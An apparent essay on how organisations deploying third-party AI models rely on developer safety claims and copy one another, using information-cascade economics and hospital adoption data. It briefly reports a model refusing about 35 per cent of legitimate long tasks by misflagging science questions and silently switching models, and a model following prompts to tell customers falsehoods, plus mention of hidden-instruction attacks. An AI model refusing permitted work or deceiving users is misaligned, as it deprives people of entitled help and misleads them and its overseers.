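# How organisations that deploy third-party AI models inherit safety claims they have not tested

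## Who builds, who deploys and what a safety claim covers

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and adapted by many organisations to many tasks. A small number of companies, the developers, train these models and publish claims about their safety. Far more organisations are deployers, which use a system built on someone else's model with their own staff, customers or patients. This division of labour is fairly new. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) describes how single organisations once built machine-learning systems from data collection to final testing. Outsourcing sped up after 2022, when general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude spared businesses the cost of training their own. Surveys cited in the paper put the share of businesses with AI in their operations at 35 to 67 per cent.

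Hopkins and colleagues regard the change as healthy, since it lowers costs and lets firms specialise. It also separates the people who test a model from the people who answer for its use. A hospital or a tax office that adopts a hosted model cannot inspect its internals. It learns about the model's safety mostly from the developer's documents, and perhaps from seeing that similar organisations already use it. Whether those are good enough reasons for an organisation to skip its own tests depends first on what the developer tested. So do the consequences for all these organisations at once if their shared belief in the model's safety is wrong.

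### From developer to deployer

A hypothetical retail bank wants an assistant in its app to answer questions about fees, cards and payments. In an ordinary arrangement, the bank buys customer-service software from an application vendor. The vendor built the software on Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and reaches the model through a cloud company that hosts it.

Anthropic controls the most but knows little about the bank. It trains the model, fixes its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and decides when to release a successor. It has the training data and the full test results, but it sees little of what the vendor built on top of the model or what the bank's customers ask. Developers that sell mainly to businesses also lack this kind of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly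 scoring of what developers disclose, notes that IBM and Writer both report lacking information from deployers about how intensively they use the models and for what purposes.

The cloud host runs the weights on its own machines. It can change the hardware, the region and, in some arrangements, the model's numerical precision. Lowering the precision (quantization) saves money and can shift outputs slightly.

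The vendor does most of the customisation. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every customer message. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, and this changes the model's weights. It sets up retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents, here the bank's fee schedules and product terms, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. If the assistant can also take actions with little human involvement, such as blocking a lost card, it is an agent. The vendor can also add guardrails, which are controls around the model that check or block inputs, outputs or actions. Developers have their own guardrails. Those on the first Fable model included classifiers, which Anthropic describes as "separate AI systems that detect potential misuse" in a passage quoted in Interconnects'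 *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

The bank chooses the documents and some of the settings, and it sees the conversations and complaints. It cannot see the weights and may never see the whole system prompt.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, would class the vendor as a "downstream developer", someone who modifies another company's foundation model. They say that a downstream firm may lack the access or information to spot risks in its own changes, and that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every change others might make.

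*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats the supply chain as a graph of organisations, in which the behaviour of an upstream organisation affects everyone downstream, including the end users. A straight line from Anthropic to the bank simplifies this graph, which can also contain loops. If chat logs from the bank's assistant went back into Anthropic's training data, the bank would be both upstream and downstream of Anthropic.

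### One claim, taken apart

Strictly defined, a safety claim is a statement that a named model version, in a stated configuration, stayed within a stated limit on a stated test. Developers publish many of these claims in system cards, long documents that accompany a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Both models use the same weights. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is offered to vetted customers with some of those safeguards relaxed.

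Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single-message requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", which matters to any firm about to offer the model to the public. When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its own chat site, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved the results.

Anthropic tested the final training snapshot of Mythos 5.1 in two configurations, apparently one without a product's system prompt and one with claude.ai's. It used its standard set of requests in areas that its Usage Policy covers, and measured how often the response was undesirable. In the executive summary, Anthropic compares the model with its predecessors but doesn't state what rate of undesirable responses would have counted as a failure.

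A number would be of limited help. *Section 8*, an outside summary of an earlier card, gives Claude Mythos Preview a harmless response rate of 97.84 per cent, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Roughly one harmful test request in 46 therefore drew a response that did not count as harmless. Whether that rate is acceptable for a bank depends on how hard the test requests were and how many like them its customers send. The tests also change, so a figure from one card may not be comparable with the figure in the next. The same summary lists three changes to the categories since previous cards, and for Claude Sonnet 5 Anthropic updated part of its multi-turn suite, the tests that run over a whole conversation.

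The claim doesn't cover several things the bank would want to know. The bank is buying Fable, but Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos. Fable's extra safeguards should make it no worse, but they target misuse in fields like biology and cybersecurity, and a bank worries more about fraud. Anthropic had already used Mythos results to describe Fable when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It measured the alignment of Mythos 5 (roughly, how seldom the model deceives or helps with misuse) and sensibly inferred that Fable 5's level "will be similar", since the underlying model is the same.

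The system prompt matters more. The improvement Anthropic measured came from claude.ai's instructions, but the bank's assistant runs on the vendor's. So Anthropic's own evidence is that configuration affects the result, and Anthropic never tested the bank's configuration. The technical reasons a result can fail to carry over need separate treatment.

This card is more open than most. Anthropic states which configuration each section evaluated, acknowledges that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and reports unfavourable results.

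### What the bank assumes

The bank has to believe a number of things about its assistant before launching it. The table compares seven of these beliefs with what Anthropic tested for the 5.1 models.

| The bank assumes that the assistant | Did the developer test it? |
|---|---|
| 1. refuses harmful requests | Yes, on Mythos 5.1, with mixed results |
| 2. refuses them under the vendor's system prompt | No; Anthropic used claude.ai's prompt |
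| 3. refuses them with the bank's documents loaded | No; Anthropic never had the documents |
| 4. ignores instructions hidden in text it reads | In part: an outside benchmark, plus coding, computer use and browsing |
| 5. states the bank's fees and terms correctly | No; Anthropic tested general factual questions |
| 6. tells customers nothing false, even if the system prompt asks for it | Yes, and it did worse than recent Claude models |
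| 7. will behave the same next month | No; a test before release cannot settle this |

Each "no" marks an inherited assumption, something the deployer has not tested but relies on because of the developer's claims or because other firms have adopted the model. The remedy is local validation, which means testing the model on the deployer's own data, task and users, before and during use.

The sixth row differs because the bank could have found the answer in the developer's published results. Anthropic reports that, where the harm looks low, Mythos 5.1 follows system prompts that ask for false statements more often than recent models do. A vendor's prompt telling the assistant to say that an offer ends tonight would be close to that case. If the bank assumed the assistant would be honest here, the developer's own results would be evidence against that assumption.

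The seventh row depends on several unstated assumptions, including that the model version does not change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the 5.1 card. A buyer can often stay on a fixed version for a while. Anthropic will not retire 5.2 before 9 November 2027, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a software directory listing.

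A model's guardrails can change faster than its weights. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the card's changelog of 11 June already refers to "the initial version" of one set of safeguards. Users had been unable to see some of these safeguards at work. thezvi's newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's apology, which calls the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff".

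The bank also assumes that the model it chose is the one answering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which, by the evaluators' account, Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of long tasks. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. A separate log event recorded the switch, but the response did not. Questions about overdraft fees should trigger such filters far less often, but a vendor that never reads the log would not know when they did.

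Finally, deployers need the model to remain available. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the date on the card, following a US export-control directive. The company has since released newer versions of both.

### What reaches the deployer

Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure, and the average score was 40.69. The 2024 average was 58, but the drop is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new, only 9 carried over unchanged, and 7 companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before. A deployer, such as a bank, can learn more from the individual indicators than from the total. Twelve of the 13 developers published evaluations of what their models can do. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release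 and published the results with the model, and only IBM supplied the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat the work. Three published evidence on how well their mitigations work.

No developer disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its capability tests, so a reader cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorised test material. Six developers, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no protocol for versioning and retiring models, which leaves their customers poorly placed to deal with the issue in the seventh row of the table. Developers did better at advising those who build on their models, averaging 75 per cent on the indicators for downstream mitigations. All these scores are for flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, and newer models have since replaced many of them.

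The bank, though, buys from a vendor, and less information is public at that stage. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of information on safety, evaluation and impact for each agent, 240 fields in all, and found nothing public for 135. Information was missing most often for enterprise products, at 66 per cent of fields, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card covering the agent itself as well as the model inside it.

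These figures count missing disclosures, and a vendor may test without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. They also left out products built for a single domain, so a specialist banking product might do better or worse. Still, a buyer who finds no test results cannot tell whether a product is untested or its results are unpublished. Staufer and colleagues warn buyers of "false assurance from model-only documentation", since much of an agent's safety-relevant behaviour comes from its tools, memory and policies.

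The two indexes together suggest that openness is not a major factor in the choice of a model, perhaps because capability and price matter more. The three highest scores in the Transparency Index went to IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues think business customers may demand more openness because they take on the model's risks. Yet Staufer and colleagues found that almost every agent they studied runs on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers scored in the middle of the table, with OpenAI at 35 and Google at 41.

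Information that does get passed on can also degrade. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that AI supply chains often grow with little documentation of who depends on whom. Hopkins and colleagues went further and worked out a case mathematically. In their set-up each firm in a chain must explain its model's decisions, where an explanation is a linear approximation of how the output responds to small changes in the input. No firm can probe its suppliers' models directly. It takes the explanation that its supplier hands over, which contains some estimation error, and combines it with its own by the chain rule of calculus. For a straight chain of *d* firms, the expected squared error at the downstream end is at most

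error at the end ≤ C^(d−1) × error at the top + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)),

where C and K are constants that depend on how noisy the estimates are and how sensitive each model is to its inputs. When C is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If C were 2, four firms in a row could multiply the original error by eight, before counting what each adds. The proof assumes smooth models and independent errors that average zero.

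They then simulated the effect with small neural networks on synthetic data, comparing the passed-along explanation with one computed from access to the whole chain. The two explanations agreed less as chains got longer and as each firm used more suppliers. A person who used the passed-along explanation to try to overturn a decision would have had to change more about themselves than necessary.

The exponential bound should not be applied to safety claims about a bank's assistant, because a safety claim is not a linear explanation and the assistant is very different from a toy network. Hopkins and colleagues do say that the result is a reason to be careful with any information that passes along a chain. They also observe that a firm usually knows its direct suppliers, sometimes its suppliers' suppliers, and seldom the rest, which probably applies more directly here. The bank knows its vendor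 and perhaps the name of the model, but it has no obvious way of learning that a filter two links up the chain has begun sending some questions to a different model.

The documents tend to leave testing the finished assistant to the customer, without quite saying so. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic refers readers to a Usage Policy that contains "our requirements for uses in high-risk and other specific scenarios". Vendors leave more to the customer. Staufer and colleagues found that agent-building platforms such as Salesforce's and Zapier's generally offer guardrails as optional modules, with little information on built-in protection. The closest match to the bank's vendor in their study is HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses assemble agents on OpenAI models. HubSpot reports that an outside firm ran a penetration test, but gives neither the method nor the results. Customers are responsible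 for guardrails specific to the agent.

Some customers do run their own tests, as Anthropic noted of those with early access to Fable 5 when it launched the model. The invented bank could check the second, third and fifth rows of the table in the same way, with the vendor's prompt and its own documents in place. Nobody further up the chain can do this.

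## How watching others adopt can stop a firm from testing

A bank that cannot inspect how its AI assistant works can look at what other banks have bought. If five competitors already run the same model, that looks like evidence that the model is safe, and it costs less than a test. Economists have studied this kind of reasoning since the early 1990s and found that copying can make sense for each firm but still leave a whole market relying on very little evidence.

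Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave the theory of information cascades its usual form in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an information cascade, it is rational to copy earlier choices regardless of one's own evidence. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same conclusion, that people do what others are doing instead of using their own information and that the result is inefficient. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021; final version 2024) reviews the thirty years of research that followed.

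### Firms choosing in turn

Suppose several firms must each decide whether to adopt an AI model. The model is either safe enough for all of them or unsafe for all of them, and the two are equally likely at the start. Adopting a safe model is worth as much as rejecting an unsafe one. Each firm runs one test, which we assume for now is free, and the test gives the right verdict with probability *p*, between a half and one. The result is the firm's private signal. The firms decide one at a time, in an order they all know, and each sees the earlier firms' choices but not their test results.

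Let *p* be 0.7. Firm 1 has only its own test to go on, so it adopts the model if it passes and rejects it if it fails. Everyone can therefore infer the test result from the firm's decision. Suppose it adopts.

Firm 2 has two pieces of evidence, its own result and Firm 1's. If the model also passed Firm 2's test, Firm 2 adopts it. If the model failed, the two results cancel out and Firm 2 is back at even odds. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a firm in this position tosses a coin.

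Suppose that Firm 2 also adopts. Firm 3 knows that the first adoption came from a pass. The second probably did too, but it may have come from a fail and a coin toss. If the model is safe, the probability of both firms adopting is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½, or 0.595. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½, or 0.195. Before looking at its own test, Firm 3 should therefore put the chance that the model is safe at 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75 per cent. If the model failed that test, the chance drops to about 57 per cent. This is still better than even, so Firm 3 adopts whether the model passes or fails, and its test has no effect on the decision.

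Firm 4 can see that Firm 3 would have adopted either way, so it learns nothing from Firm 3's choice. Firm 4 is therefore in the same position as Firm 3 and also adopts, as does every firm after it. Even after a hundred adoptions, the market's choice is based only on what Firms 1 and 2 knew. If Firms 1 and 2 had both rejected the model, every later firm would have rejected it too. If they had made opposite choices, those choices would have cancelled out, and Firm 3 would have been in the same position as Firm 1.

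Cascades start quickly. At *p* = 0.7, the first two firms set one off 79 per cent of the time. After ten firms, the chance that none has begun is about 1 in 2,500.

They are also often wrong. Each pair of firms starts a correct cascade with probability p(p+1)/2, starts a wrong one with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, or splits, in which case the next pair begins again. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is correct is therefore

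P(correct cascade) = p(p+1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At *p* = 0.7 this is 1.19/1.58, or about 0.753. In roughly one market in four, nearly everyone ends up adopting an unsafe model or rejecting a safe one. A firm that relied only on its own test would be right 70 per cent of the time, so watching the others makes it about five percentage points more likely to be right.

Pooling the tests would help much more. If eleven firms shared their results and went with the majority, they would be right with probability 0.922. In a market of any size this evidence exists, since every firm that joined the cascade has a test result it didn't use. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, at any level of accuracy, seeing only earlier firms' choices brings less than half the improvement that seeing all their results would. At an accuracy of 0.7, it brings less than a fifth. The figure for eleven firms assumes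 that their tests go wrong independently. If all eleven had run the same public benchmark, their combined results would provide closer to one test's worth of evidence.

Whether firms adopt depends heavily on the order of test results, which is a matter of luck. If the first four tests come out pass, pass, fail, fail, every firm adopts, but if the same results come in the order fail, fail, pass, pass, every firm rejects.

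### When a test costs money

Firms in this set-up run their tests, even if they then ignore the results. If a test costs something and is optional, a firm may skip it. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Firm 1 is right half the time without a test and 70 per cent of the time with one, so it will pay up to 0.2 for the test.

Firm 2 can copy Firm 1 without paying for a test and be right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose Firm 1 adopts and Firm 2 considers running its own test. If the model passes, Firm 2 adopts, which it would have done anyway. If the model fails, the odds are even, and adopting is as good as rejecting. Firm 2 is right 70 per cent of the time with or without the test, so it has no reason to pay for one, however small the cost. Firm 3 can work this out, so it knows that Firm 2's adoption adds no information, and it reasons the same way. Only Firm 1 ever tests.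 The whole market is right with probability *p*, here 0.70, which is lower than when tests were free.

None of these firms has been careless, since each is as accurate as it would have been on its own test, and all but Firm 1 have saved the cost of a test. But copying makes their errors coincide. If a hundred firms each tested and followed their own results, about thirty would choose wrongly, whereas if ninety-nine of them copy Firm 1, there is a 30 per cent chance that all hundred choose wrongly. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a regulator, or a customer who relies on several of these firms, would much prefer that each firm followed its own test.

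Copying can also leave firms less accurate than if each had tested for itself. Suppose that one time in ten, the market hears the opposite of what Firm 1 chose, perhaps because people mistook an abandoned trial for a full deployment. A firm that copies what it heard is right 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Running its own test would raise that to 70 per cent, but the test isn't worth buying at any price above 0.04. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that later firms, which hear the same garbled report, do no better. They offer this as one way that a group can make worse decisions than its members would separately, although each firm still comes out ahead after counting what it saves on tests.

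Ali (2018), in *Herding with costly information*, examines how far this effect extends when firms have different testing costs and can choose among several tests. He starts from the decision-theory principle that a firm buys information only if it could change the firm's decision. From this he derives the condition for a market to settle only on correct choices in the long run. At every level of shared confidence short of certainty, there must be some chance that a firm will buy a test that could overturn that confidence.

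That condition is hard to meet when the choice is yes or no. Suppose the market is 95 per cent confident that a model is safe. If the model failed a test that is 70 per cent accurate, a firm's confidence would fall only to 89 per cent. The firm would still adopt the model, so it won't pay for the test. Only a test that is more than 95 per cent accurate could change its decision, and that test would also have to be cheap, because a firm that is already nearly sure will pay very little to be surer. Ali's theorem covers only where beliefs end up, so a market could meet his condition and still spend years using the wrong model. He notes that behaviour in the short and medium run is too complicated to work out without further assumptions.

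Ali also compares separate firms with a central planner who makes every decision in turn and sees every test result. If weak tests were free and strong ones unaffordable, the planner would eventually learn the truth, but separate firms might never learn it. A firm deciding for itself has no reason to consider how its test results could improve later decisions, as the planner does. Economists call the resulting loss an information externality.

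Wrong cascades still occur when firms can ask one another what they found for a small fee. In a version of the model that Bikhchandani and colleagues consider, a firm sees what an earlier firm chose and can pay to learn how confident that firm was. At some point the earlier choices are reliable enough that a firm would rather copy its predecessor than pay to ask.

### Leaders, silent rejections and public reports

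Real markets differ from this line of identical firms in ways that can make cascades start sooner or last longer. For example, some firms are better at testing than others. Suppose tests are free again and Firm 1 is a large bank whose evaluation team is right 71 per cent of the time, against 70 for everyone else. If Firm 2's test disagrees with the bank's choice, Firm 2 now copies the bank instead of tossing a coin, because the bank's result is slightly better evidence than its own. Every later firm copies the bank too. The whole market therefore relies on the bank's test and is right 71 per cent of the time instead of 75. As Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992, the later firms would be better off if the leader were slightly worse at testing than they are.

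A better-informed firm does less harm when it decides later, because it is more likely to trust its own test and can then break a wrong cascade. Some courts, such as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, have followed this logic by having judges vote in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from deferring to senior ones. Markets tend towards the opposite order, because the firms with the best evidence have the least to gain by waiting. In Zhang's version of the theory, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in the survey, every firm waits until the best-informed one acts, and then all the others follow at once.

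Another difference is that firms seldom see rejections. A vendor can put its customers' names on its website, but it has no reason to list the companies that tried the product and rejected it. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck studied a market in which buyers see only the number of adoptions, not how many others have already considered the product. Only cascades of adoption can occur there, and in a large market one is certain to occur whether the product is good or bad. But if a firm knows that a model has been on sale for a year and has three customers, it can guess that others considered the model and declined. Herrera and Hörner found that cascades of rejection become possible again when buyers can reason like this.

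The example so far also assumes that each firm interprets the others' decisions correctly. Firm 12 sees ten or eleven adoptions in a row, knows that nearly all of them are copies, and stays about 75 per cent confident that the model is safe. A real purchasing committee might not allow for the copying. If it treated ten adoptions as ten separate test results, each 70 per cent accurate, it would put the odds that the model is safe at (0.7/0.3)¹⁰ to 1, or nearly 4,800 to 1. It would be more than 99.9 per cent confident based on only two firms' evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating information from several people as independent when it has a common source.

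In Bohren's analysis of this mistake, some buyers can see earlier choices and others cannot, and nobody knows which are which. If buyers judge roughly correctly how common copying is, those who can see earlier choices eventually choose correctly, because the others keep adding independent evidence. If buyers greatly underestimate copying, they can become certain of the wrong answer. If they overestimate it by enough, they never settle on an answer, because they dismiss even a long run of adoptions as copying.

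A developer's safety claim is a public report that every firm can read before choosing. Such a report can make firms' choices worse if it is accurate enough to follow but less accurate than the evidence it displaces. Suppose the report is right 71 per cent of the time and comes out before Firm 1 decides. Even Firm 1 then follows the report when its own test disagrees, so no firm's test affects any choice. The market is right 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent without the report. A report that was right more than 75.3 per cent of the time would help, and a very accurate one would help a lot.

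If tests cost money and a report is just as accurate as a firm's own test, even Firm 1 has no reason to buy a test, so no firm tests.

The timing of a report matters too. Once a cascade is under way, later choices carry no information, so a public report has none to displace and can only help. The report doesn't need to be very accurate to make firms' own tests count again. After two adoptions, firms are 75 per cent confident in the model. Suppose an unfavourable public report then appears, with an accuracy of 0.68, slightly below that of a single firm's test. Confidence falls to about 59 per cent, so firms still think the model is more likely safe than not. But if the model fails the next firm's test, that firm's confidence drops to 38 per cent and it rejects the model. Without the report, it would have adopted regardless of the result. The report would have the same effect after ten thousand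 adoptions, unless firms had mistaken copied decisions for independent evidence. In that case, it would hardly affect them, since their confidence would stay above 99.9 per cent.

Repeated public reports improve the odds further. Bikhchandani and colleagues considered a line of a thousand individuals, each with a private signal that is right 75 per cent of the time. Without public reports, they end up in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. Each report is no more accurate than a single private signal, but an average of one report over the whole line raises the figure to 86 per cent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 per cent.

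Even the suspicion that something has changed can end a cascade. In another of their examples, the right answer has a 5 per cent chance of changing after the hundredth choice. Nobody can tell whether it has, so the next person goes back to using private evidence, and the crowd's behaviour reverses more than 9 per cent of the time. A new version of an AI model might have the same effect if customers know about the switch, since it gives them a reason to stop relying on old choices.

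### When cascades do not form

The basic version of the theory assumes that firms never find out how earlier adopters fared, which isn't always true. If an unsafe model failed quickly and in public, the failures would correct the market. But even public results may not lead the market to the better product. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with two products, in which everyone learns what a product is worth as soon as anyone has tried it. Product A is worth either 1 or −1, and product B either 2 or −2. If the early buyers try A and find that it is worth 1, the market can stay with A for ever and never discover that B is worth 2. Important safety failures may also be rare. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations will probably not show up in an early adopter's pilot.

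A firm may also choose what share of its customer queries to hand to a model, which reveals roughly how confident it is and lets later firms learn from that. With enough options, cascades settle close to the right choice, but adding only a few can make matters worse. Suppose that firms may also choose a half-scale rollout, and that the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the right one. If tests are right 70 per cent of the time, a firm that follows its own result expects to lose 0.3, while a half-scale rollout loses exactly 0.25 whichever choice is right. Firm 1 therefore picks the half-scale rollout regardless of its test result, so later firms learn nothing from its choice and do the same. With five options instead of three, the typical error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if tests are right only 51 per cent of the time, even forty-nine options are no better than three.

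In Banerjee's model, people copy their predecessors exactly even though they have a continuous range of options. Only the exactly right choice earns a reward, so nobody gains by adjusting a predecessor's choice slightly towards their own evidence. Ali finds that when every small change in confidence changes the best choice, firms in a market will learn the truth even from weak tests, as long as some of them can get those tests at almost no cost.

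If tests are free and occasionally produce almost conclusive evidence, the market eventually reaches the right answer. Even a small fixed cost that no firm can avoid is enough to prevent this.

Another way out is for some firms to decide without seeing what the others chose. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such firms "sacrificial lambs", since they give up the benefit of other firms' experience and the rest gain from their independent choices. Very few are needed. In one result by Acemoglu and others, the *n*th firm in line has a 1 in *n* chance of seeing nobody else's choice, which works out at seven or eight isolated firms among the first thousand, and the firms that can see others still become almost certain to choose correctly. A company could do something similar by having its evaluation team report before learning what competitors use. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues likewise suggested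 that a doctor giving a second opinion should perhaps not hear the first doctor's view.

When firms' needs vary, cascades should start later and happen less often, because a hospital learns less from a retailer's choice than from another hospital's. High stakes can also restore the value of testing. Suppose that for a hospital, adopting an unsafe model does four times as much harm as adopting a safe one does good. The hospital should adopt only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the model is safe. If it sees one firm adopt the model after testing it, it becomes 70 per cent confident, so it would turn the model down. A pass on its own test would raise that to about 84 per cent, and it would adopt. Because the test can change its decision, by Ali's principle the hospital may be willing to pay for it.

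Variety in firms' needs helps only if firms take it into account. When a firm can't see what earlier adopters needed, it can copy one with very different needs and end up with a model that suits it badly. And if safety testing costs even a little, variety doesn't guarantee that firms will correctly judge whether a model is safe, which is the question they all share.

### Other reasons for choosing alike

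A cascade would lead every firm to use the same few models, but so would several other causes, and those call for different responses. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for three signs of a cascade: the popular choice has little to do with merit, people abandon it after small shocks, and some of them ignore their own information. Each of the other explanations predicts something different on at least one of these points.

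The simplest explanation for firms choosing the same model is that it really is better, and each firm has found this out for itself. Late adopters would then have test results supporting their choice, just as early ones would, and firms that couldn't see each other would pick the same model. Cascades, by contrast, depend on a few early choices, so separate groups can settle on different products. When Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran several online music markets independently, the songs' popularity rankings were only weakly related from one market to the next.

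Compatibility may also explain why firms choose the same model. A widely used model may come with more tools, more integrations and more staff who know how to work with it, so each adoption makes the next more worthwhile. Economists call this a positive payoff externality. It encourages copying even among firms with perfect information, who might knowingly choose the less safe of two models because everything else connects to it. As the number of users grows, so do the benefits of compatibility, which makes a popular model harder to dislodge, whereas the evidence behind a cascade stays as thin as it was at the start. Uniformity is also likely to be lower where switching models is easy. If firms crowd onto one model even though crowding makes it slower or more expensive, a cascade becomes a more likely explanation and compatibility a less likely one.

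Managers may also copy other firms to protect themselves. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes mimic others' investment decisions and ignore substantive information of their own because they care about their reputations in the labour market. In their account, good managers tend to receive similar signals, so a manager who agrees with the others looks like a good one. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in their comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the argument doesn't need this assumption, except in degenerate cases. In a cascade, copying is the best choice for the firm given what it can see, whereas reputational copying may be bad for the firm and good only for the manager. Evidence of reputational copying would include unfavourable test results on file that should have changed the decision but didn't, managers giving different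 advice in private, and owners who run their own firms copying less than hired executives.

Finally, firms may be relying on a competent central tester, such as the developer or a government institute. If the tester is right 95 per cent of the time and a firm's own test is right only 70 per cent of the time, the firm does best to follow the tester. From outside this looks like a cascade, since everyone chooses the same model and hardly anyone tests, but the firms would be responding to the tester's report and not to one another. Adoption would rise when the report came out, however few firms had adopted by then, and would fall if the tester withdrew it. Firms could say which test they were relying on and what it covered, and would run their own tests for anything it left out. A bank could reasonably leave it to Anthropic to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but not whether it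 states the bank's fees correctly.

The table sets out what each cause predicts on the same three points.

| Cause of the uniform choice | Which firms have tested? | What if firms could not see each other's choices? | What follows mildly bad news about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Mostly the earliest, if tests cost money | More would test, and choices would vary | Many reconsider, and some leave |
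| Real quality | Firms throughout the line | Little would change | Few leave, since each has its own evidence |
| Compatibility benefits | Any of them; tests matter less than fit | Choices would vary, and firms would ask what others use | Few leave, and fewer the more users there are |
| Managers' reputations | Possibly many, with some results ignored | Managers would follow their own evidence | Few leave until others do |
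| A competent central tester | Few, except on what the tester left out | Little would change | It depends on whether the tester revises its report |

These causes can operate together. A firm might adopt a model because a respected competitor did, and keep it because its software now depends on it. Correlation neglect also makes the last column harder to interpret, because firms that mistake copied decisions for evidence dismiss bad news much as firms with real evidence do. Dates, test records and reactions to news are therefore better evidence of why firms adopted a model than the number of adopters, which reveals little.

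Bikhchandani and colleagues say there has been little attention to whether firms that follow the crowd choose better than firms that depart from it. In the basic set-up, followers are better informed on average because they have seen more choices. If testing costs money and firms see each other's choices imperfectly, the firms that depart from the crowd are better informed on average, because they are the ones that ran a test.

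## What adoption records show about copying and testing

If organisations copy one another's choice of AI model, adoption records should show some trace of it. Ideally, a researcher would know when each organisation adopted the model, whether it had tested the model by then, what the test found and which earlier adopters it could see. Hospital announcements, surveys and download counts each supply one or two of these facts. This evidence isn't enough to confirm a cascade of copying, but it weakens some other explanations for why organisations choose the same model, and in some places it weakens the cascade explanation too.

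### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

The Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-Sen University announced on 10 February 2025 that it was using DeepSeek, a language model from China that anyone can download and run without paying its developer. Within a month, 33 of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals had announced 37 deployments, according to *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), which reviewed the official websites and WeChat accounts of all 100. It found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals by the end of June. Hospitals intended 35 of these to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatments or drugs, where a mistake could injure a patient.

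In 21 of the 58 disclosures, the hospital mentioned an assessment before deployment. In 13 it gave results, and in 5 it named risks and countermeasures. No hospital described its test data or method. The models in the other 37 deployments may also have been tested, because a hospital can test a model without mentioning it in a WeChat post. If the disclosures are accurate, hospitals assessed between 36 and 100 per cent of the deployments beforehand. The reviewers believe that most hospitals skipped a comprehensive assessment because they deployed the model so soon after its January release. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based only on timing, and a small test need not take long. Half of the published DeepSeek studies in the review used 21 cases or fewer.

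The first published study of DeepSeek on clinical cases appeared on 28 February, and only one more appeared before April, though the reviewers excluded studies that used medical exam questions. A hospital that launched in mid-February was therefore not relying on competent outside testing, unless it treated general benchmarks as clinical evidence. There is also little sign that each hospital had established the model's quality for itself. Hospitals that gave figures for diagnostic accuracy reported 90 to 100 per cent, while published studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62 to 88.9 per cent. The reviewers suggest that hospitals may have used selected internal cases or tuned the model to their own workflows, but nobody can check this without knowing the hospitals' methods.

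Thirty-three hospitals deployed the model in a month. They may have copied one another in a cascade, but the release of a free and capable model also gave them all the same reason to act at once, and they might have done so even if none could see the others. When tests cost money, most of the assessments in a cascade should come from the first few adopters. The published totals do not show whether the 21 assessments came early or late, but someone could check because the reviewers dated each deployment.

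The reviewers attribute part of the rush to competitive pressure, amplified by social media, on hospitals that did not want to look technologically backward. If so, those hospitals were copying for the sake of reputation. The reviewers took this idea from an earlier article and did not measure the pressure.

### Testing in US hospitals

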